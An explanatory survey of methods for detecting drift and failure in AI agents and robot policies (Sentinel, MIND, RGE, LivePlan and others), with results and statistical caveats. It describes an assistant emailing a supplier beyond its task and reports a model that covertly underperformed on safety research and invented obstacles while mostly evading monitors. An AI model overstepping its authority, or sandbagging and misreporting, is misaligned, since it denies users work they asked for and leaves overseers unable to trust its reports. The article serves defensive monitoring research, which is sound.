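Suppose a user asks an office assistant built on a language model to find a supplier's March invoice and report the total. The assistant searches the mailbox and opens the invoice, then opens the supplier's other invoices to check for corrections. It decides that one of them is too high and emails the supplier to dispute it, which the user never asked it to do. A monitor that scores each step alone would probably find nothing unusual, because office assistants search mailboxes, read invoices and send emails all the time.

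Comparing the run with one correct run doesn't solve this, because most tasks have many valid solutions. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines the start of drift as the step from which the run no longer matches any valid way of doing the task. In the example, reading the other invoices may still be reasonable, so people could disagree about whether the drift starts there or with the email. An agent can also drift, return to its task for a few steps and drift again, so a few normal steps don't show that the problem is over.

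The right response to an alarm depends on what the agent has already done. If it has only read things, the operators can reset its message history to an earlier step. If a misleading document caused the drift and is still in the mailbox, the agent will probably read it again, so it also needs a warning. Resetting the history doesn't unsend an email or restore a deleted file. It helps if the monitor logs every change the agent makes, so a person can see what needs repair.

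### Sentinel

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) divides failures of a robot's policy, the program that controls it, into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the robot switches between conflicting movements and may hit something. In a failure of progress, it moves steadily but stalls, wanders off or puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel runs a separate monitor for each kind and raises an alarm if either monitor does.

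The monitor for erratic failures uses the way these policies plan. From the current camera image, the policy produces a plan for its next several movements. The robot carries out the first few, and the policy then plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. If the policy is working well, the two should roughly agree on the movements they share. The check has four steps:

1. Sample many plans each time the policy plans.
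2. Compare the new set of plans with the previous set over the movements they share, using a statistical distance $\hat{D}$ between the two sets.
3. Add up these distances from the start of the run:

$$\eta_J = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \hat{D}(P_{j-1}, P_j)$$

4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

Here $P_j$ is the set of plans from the $j$-th planning point. The monitor uses a set because a good policy may have two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Two single plans could then differ a lot by chance, while two sets would contain the same mix of options.

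Unlike a CUSUM statistic, the total never falls, so small inconsistencies add up even in a normal run. A slow but successful run could therefore cause a false alarm.

To detect failures of progress, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video. The model receives the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is on course to finish. The main tests used GPT-4o, which took an average of 14 seconds to answer. That delay is acceptable when the robot has stalled, but too long to stop it from knocking something over.

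In one simulated task, two robot arms had to close a box. Agia changed the size and shape of the box, after which the policy succeeded in only 41% of runs and usually failed erratically. All the monitors except GPT-4o used thresholds set on 50 successful runs under normal conditions:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal images, policy's own features | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
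| Distance from normal images, CLIP features | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| Consistency of plans | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |

The distance monitors flagged every run because they detected the new box rather than the failures. The first monitor raised its alarm after 1.6 seconds on average, probably before the robot had done anything wrong.

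Sentinel's consistency check and its vision-language model miss different failures. The consistency check caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed to make progress, because a policy can stick consistently to a bad plan. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. The vision-language model misses erratic movements that are hard to see on video. It also needs the video. Given only a single image, GPT-4o flagged every run of the box task. A current model might well be faster and more accurate, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

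Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. The consistency check alone caught eight failures, and GPT-4o alone caught nine. Catching ten out of ten failures gives a 95% lower bound of 74% on the detection rate. The threshold was set from only ten successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

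Agia acknowledges that the two kinds of failure may not cover every failure. For example, a robot could smoothly put a lid on a jar without sealing it. Its plans would be consistent, and the task would look finished on video.

### Monitors trained on failed runs

Neither part of Sentinel needs examples of failure. A team that has recorded failed runs can also train a monitor on them, but it first has to decide how to label the steps. Marking when each run went wrong takes a lot of expert time. Labelling every step of a failed run as a failure is easy but misleading, since a robot that drops a carrot beside the bowl may have picked it up correctly.

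Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor that needs only one label per run, success or failure. It reads the policy's internal features with a small recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps forward, and gives each step a failure score $s_t$. The first training rule compares a failed run with a successful one:

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

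This penalty is zero only when the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest score in the successful run by at least the margin $m$. The rule doesn't specify where in the failed run the high score should occur, so the network has to learn which moment best indicates failure. A second rule finds the point where the score rises most sharply and trains the network to give a higher average score after that point than before it.

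The next table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 50%. Tasks are "familiar" if they were in the monitor's training data and "new" otherwise. OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ are policies that follow written instructions.

| Policy and test | Mahalanobis, familiar | Mahalanobis, new | Hide-and-Seek, familiar | Hide-and-Seek, new |
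|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated (LIBERO-10) | 67.0% | 51.3% | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| $\pi_0$, simulated (LIBERO-10) | 78.8% | 63.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated (VLABench) | 63.7% | 61.1% | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, cubes | 68.3% | 68.1% | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, kitchen | 77.9% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

Training on failures helped in every comparison. The distance scores did worse even though Park and colleagues also gave them examples of failure, which means they weren't pure novelty monitors. But the advantage was small on new VLABench tasks, where a nearest-neighbour score reached 70.4%, a point behind Hide-and-Seek.

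The new tasks used the same simulators and robot as the familiar ones, so many of the failures were probably of familiar kinds, such as missed grasps. The figures are also averages over thresholds set to allow false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs, which is more than many operators would accept.

Novelty scores do better in another comparison. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also trains a monitor on failed runs, but this one uses camera images and the planned movements. It predicts how those movements will change the scene and raises an alarm if the current or predicted scene resembles a failure. On simulated tasks with OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 77%, compared with 81% for FIPER, which combines the novelty of the image with uncertainty about the next action. FIPER was also slightly more accurate with $\pi_{0.5}$. With another policy, Fast-WAM, FIPER was much less accurate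 than the *ReAP* monitor, at 60% against 78%.

The larger difference was in timing. With OpenVLA, *ReAP*'s average alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run and FIPER's came at 81%, counting a missed failure as 100%. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the figures were 31% and 49%. Scenes may become clearly unusual only after something has gone wrong, which would explain why FIPER is accurate but late.

Very early alarms are also somewhat suspect. An alarm in the first second of a run that fails much later counts as an excellent result under this measure, even though the monitor may have reacted to the starting position rather than to a mistake.

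### Sparse internal features

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, measure alarms against the step where the failure began. Their monitor, MIND, also tries to show what went wrong inside the policy. It works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the policy's features. As in PLUS, this learns a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once.
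2. Give a direction a name, such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped", if that description is true at least 90% of the times the direction is active.
3. For each named direction, record whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off.
4. Combine these numbers in a linear classifier trained on successful and failed runs. Raise an alarm after three frames in a row above the threshold.

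Suppose the robot's gripper closes just short of a bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position wrongly or selected the closing action too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" isn't, the second explanation is more likely.

In simulation with $\pi_{0.5}$, Ahmed and colleagues moved and rotated the objects so that 30% of attempts failed. They compared MIND with a similar classifier trained on all the policy's features, without names:

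| | MIND | All features |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Failures caught | 99% | 95% |
| Successes flagged | 3% | 6% |
| Median delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

The test had 77 failures and 88 successes, so MIND caught about three more failures and raised about two fewer false alarms. That difference is too small to show that MIND detects failures better, but the result does show that a monitor can use only named features without losing accuracy. The comparison doesn't include a distance score, so it can't show how much either classifier gained from training on failures.

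The sequence of steps mattered. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the running averages and switching rates, AUROC on two sets of OpenVLA tasks fell from 89% to 81% and from 92% to 79%. They also tried a timer that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. It raised the alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND. A timer is a useful baseline for any monitor of this kind, since failed runs often last longer.

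Some alarms came before the failure began, so they were not reactions to it. On two sets of OpenVLA tasks, these early alarms made up 29% and 38% of all alarms from the classifier with all features. For a version of MIND that combined three scores, they made up 7% to 21% across the three sets.

Results on a physical robot were much weaker. AUROC was 70% for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 60% for stacking cups, and with so few attempts, neither was clearly better than guessing. The best variant on the stove task had an AUROC of 84%. It caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and flagged 1 of 8 successes. The best variant on the cup task caught 8 of 14 failures, but none of the four known to involve the first cup. Picking the best of several variants after the test makes both results look somewhat better than they are.

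Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. The operator stopped a failing robot after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure. In the OpenVLA simulations, failed runs continued to the time limit, and about 65% of their frames showed the failure. If this is the reason, simulated results are too optimistic for any robot that will be stopped quickly.

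The explanations are also less reliable than the alarms. A language model used the named features to write a short diagnosis of each of 48 failed OpenVLA runs, and it identified the correct type of failure in 15. An engineer could use such a diagnosis as a lead, but not as proof of the cause.

### Role, goal and evidence

For software agents, He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compare the run so far with what the user asked for. They look for three kinds of departure, which the invoice example can illustrate:

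- **Role:** the assistant does something outside its authority, such as emailing the supplier.
- **Goal:** it pursues a different objective, such as auditing all the supplier's bills.
- **Evidence:** it relies on something that neither the user nor the documents support, such as a total that isn't on the invoice.

One study first tested whether signals from single steps could detect drift in runs where an agent misused ordinary system tools. It tried nine signals, including a language model's uncertainty about the next words, each with three models. The best of the 27 combinations had an AUROC of 73%. When a language model instead scored the same runs for role, goal and evidence, AUROC was 97% to 99%.

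The live monitor, RGE, starts by having a language model list what must happen for the task to be complete and what would prove it. After each step, the model fills in a fixed form about that step, for example whether it widened the scope of the task. Fixed formulas then turn the form into three deviations between 0 and 1 and combine them into one score, $u_t$. The score gets an extra amount when all three deviations are above 0.4, so that several moderate departures count for more together. RGE also keeps a running total:

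$$s_t = \gamma\, s_{t-1} + u_t$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how much earlier evidence counts. A single high score or a high total can trigger an alarm. The reference is the user's original request, so it doesn't shift with gradual drift as a rolling average does.

In their main test, He et al. used 80 normal runs and 81 that began normally and then drifted. The tasks involved desktop software, company financial reports and hospital records. They report F1, which combines the share of drifted runs caught and the share of alarms that are correct. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, F1 was above 93% on all three kinds of task, and at most about 4% of normal runs set off an alarm. A smaller model did worse, especially on the hospital tasks.

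These are strong results, but the test was fairly favourable. He and colleagues built the drifted runs from the same three categories that RGE measures, so other kinds of drift may be harder to detect. The runs averaged only eight steps. F1 also depends on how common drift is. If RGE caught 95% of drifted runs and flagged 4.2% of normal ones, but only one run in 100 drifted, F1 would be about 31%, because most alarms would be false. In Gao's agent tests, the alarm was also less useful than a good summary figure suggested.

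In another 87 runs, the agent seemed to work on the task throughout but left a required part undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing the task. The paper calls this pseudo-consistency. F1 on these runs ranged from 0% to 98% across the three kinds of task and three models, with a median of 18%.

Most of the variation came from whether the environment shows that a task is finished. In desktop software, a changed setting or a saved file marks the end, so any further action stands out. GPT-4o reached 98% there and Qwen3.5-9B 75%. The financial and hospital tasks mostly involve reading, so an agent that rereads a document might be careful or stuck, and the record of its actions looks the same either way. Changing the threshold can't fix this, and the system would have to record more, such as a confirmation of each completed part with a link to its source.

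### A monitor for programming agents

Monitors can detect some drift from the pattern of an agent's actions alone. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which monitors agents that fix reported software bugs. To detect drift, LivePlan sorts each action into a phase, such as finding the bug or testing the fix, and applies fixed rules to the sequence, without using a language model.

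LivePlan blocks an action if the agent is stuck in a loop or skips an essential phase, such as submitting a fix without testing it. For milder signs of trouble, such as seven steps in a row in the same phase, it lets the agent continue but adds advice. The advice is either a standard message or, at most once every five steps, a suggestion from a stronger language model.

On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult real bugs, the results were:

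| Model running the agent | Bugs fixed without LivePlan | Bugs fixed with LivePlan | Newly fixed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% | 33 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% | 38 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 21 | 7 |

"Newly failed" counts bugs that the agent fixed on its own but not with LivePlan. Some of these failures happen by chance, because the agent's behavior varies between runs. An alternative that asked the stronger model for advice every five steps, whether or not anything seemed wrong, produced 11 to 17 new failures per model. Advice can do harm when there is no problem to solve, so it helps to give it only when a monitor detects one.

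The table reports the combined effect of the alarm and the advice, so it doesn't show how accurately LivePlan detects failing runs. With only the standard messages, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 25.0% of the bugs, so most of its gain came from the stronger model's suggestions.

The rules are quite a weak test for failure. Without LivePlan, 86% of runs on this benchmark contained at least one of its signs of drift. With MiniMax-M2.5, LivePlan called the stronger model in 83% of runs, although the agent could fix 52.5% of the bugs by itself. The agent must therefore have received advice it didn't need on at least a third of the bugs. This does little damage because a false alarm costs only a few cents and adds only a short message. The same rules would be unusable if every alarm stopped the agent or called a person.

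The rules also can't detect an agent that goes through every phase in the right order and submits a plausible but wrong fix.

### A simulation that caught every drifted agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, monitor the written reasoning of agents in a bank. Their method converts each piece of reasoning into a vector and averages the vectors from approved runs to get a reference, $g$. It then compares $g$ with $p$, the average of the latest 100 vectors:

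$$D = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The distance $D$ is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. In a simulation with 17 agents, the monitor flagged all seven that had drifted and none of the ten normal ones. The drifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds.

The test used randomly generated vectors, not reasoning written by a language model. Each agent's vectors varied around a fixed direction, and the test simulated drift by adding a shift of 0.6 at right angles to that direction. This shift alone turns the average vector by about 31 degrees and gives a distance of 0.14, which is above the thresholds of 0.02 to 0.054.

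For small shifts, $D$ grows roughly with the square of the shift. A shift a quarter as large would add only about 0.011 to $D$, half the lowest threshold. Random variation already brought the normal agents' $D$ values to 60% to 90% of their thresholds, so the monitor would probably flag some of these smaller shifts and miss others.

The simulation also doesn't show whether real drift moves the average. If an agent reasons badly in one case out of 100, the average hardly changes. The paper notes that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that an attacker who knows the reference could keep $D$ low while changing the agent's behaviour. A more informative test would use real reasoning, several sizes of shift and different shares of affected cases.

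The simulation shows that a common way to set the threshold can cause false alarms. This method splits the approved runs in half and compares the two averages. With 500 approved runs, each average comes from 250 vectors, but in use the monitor compares an average of 500 with an average of only 100. The variance of the difference is therefore 50% larger in use (1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, compared with 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008). In the simulation, thresholds set by the split flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest risk group. Narayanan and Nagaraj avoided this mismatch by calibrating with the same sample sizes as in use.

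### Work that gets quietly worse

An agent can also stay on its task and do it badly. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

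OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

These rates help explain why such behaviour is hard to detect in a single run. The agent leaves 90% of items incomplete under the safety description and 84% in the other condition, so an incomplete item is only 1.07 times as likely in the first case. One failure therefore gives almost no evidence of the behaviour to a monitor that checks only results.

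A comparison of many items can reveal the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about this many independent items in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.090 + 0.134)}{0.06^2} \approx 490$$

If the gap were half as large, 13% against 16%, the number would rise to about 2,160.

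Items from the same task aren't independent, because an agent that gives up early fails all the later items. With ten items per task and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the required number of items grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The team would then need about 1,810 items per group, or 181 tasks.

The comparison also needs matched tasks, because a falling completion rate in ordinary work might only mean that the work has become harder. One practical approach is to keep a set of tasks that can be described either way and run it on every new version of the model. This can show that a model underperforms on a certain kind of work, but not which results to distrust.

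### Choosing signals for different kinds of drift

Large technology companies now also offer agent monitors, such as Google's Agent Anomaly Detection (September 2026). The useful figures for any such product are its detection rate for each kind of drift and the share of normal runs it flags, ideally measured on the operator's own agents. A single overall accuracy figure could mostly reflect how well the product catches large, obvious shifts like those in the bank simulation.

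The evidence so far suggests these starting points:

| What goes wrong | Signal to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A robot moves erratically | Disagreement between successive plans | Misses steady, consistent mistakes |
| A robot stalls or calmly does the wrong thing | A vision-language model that judges progress on video | Slow, and misses subtle errors of movement |
| A robot fails in a familiar way | A classifier trained on failed runs | May miss new kinds of failure |
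| Conditions differ clearly from the reference data | A distance score | Flags harmless changes |
| A software agent loops or skips a phase | Fixed rules on the sequence of actions | Misses orderly work with a wrong result |
| A software agent leaves the user's task | Role, goal and evidence | Weak when nothing shows that the task is finished |
| An agent quietly does worse work | Matched tasks, compared over hundreds of items | Can't identify a single bad run |

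Most systems face more than one of these problems, but each added monitor adds false alarms. Operators can set stricter thresholds to keep the total acceptable, or let weaker signals trigger only a mild response, as LivePlan does with its advice.
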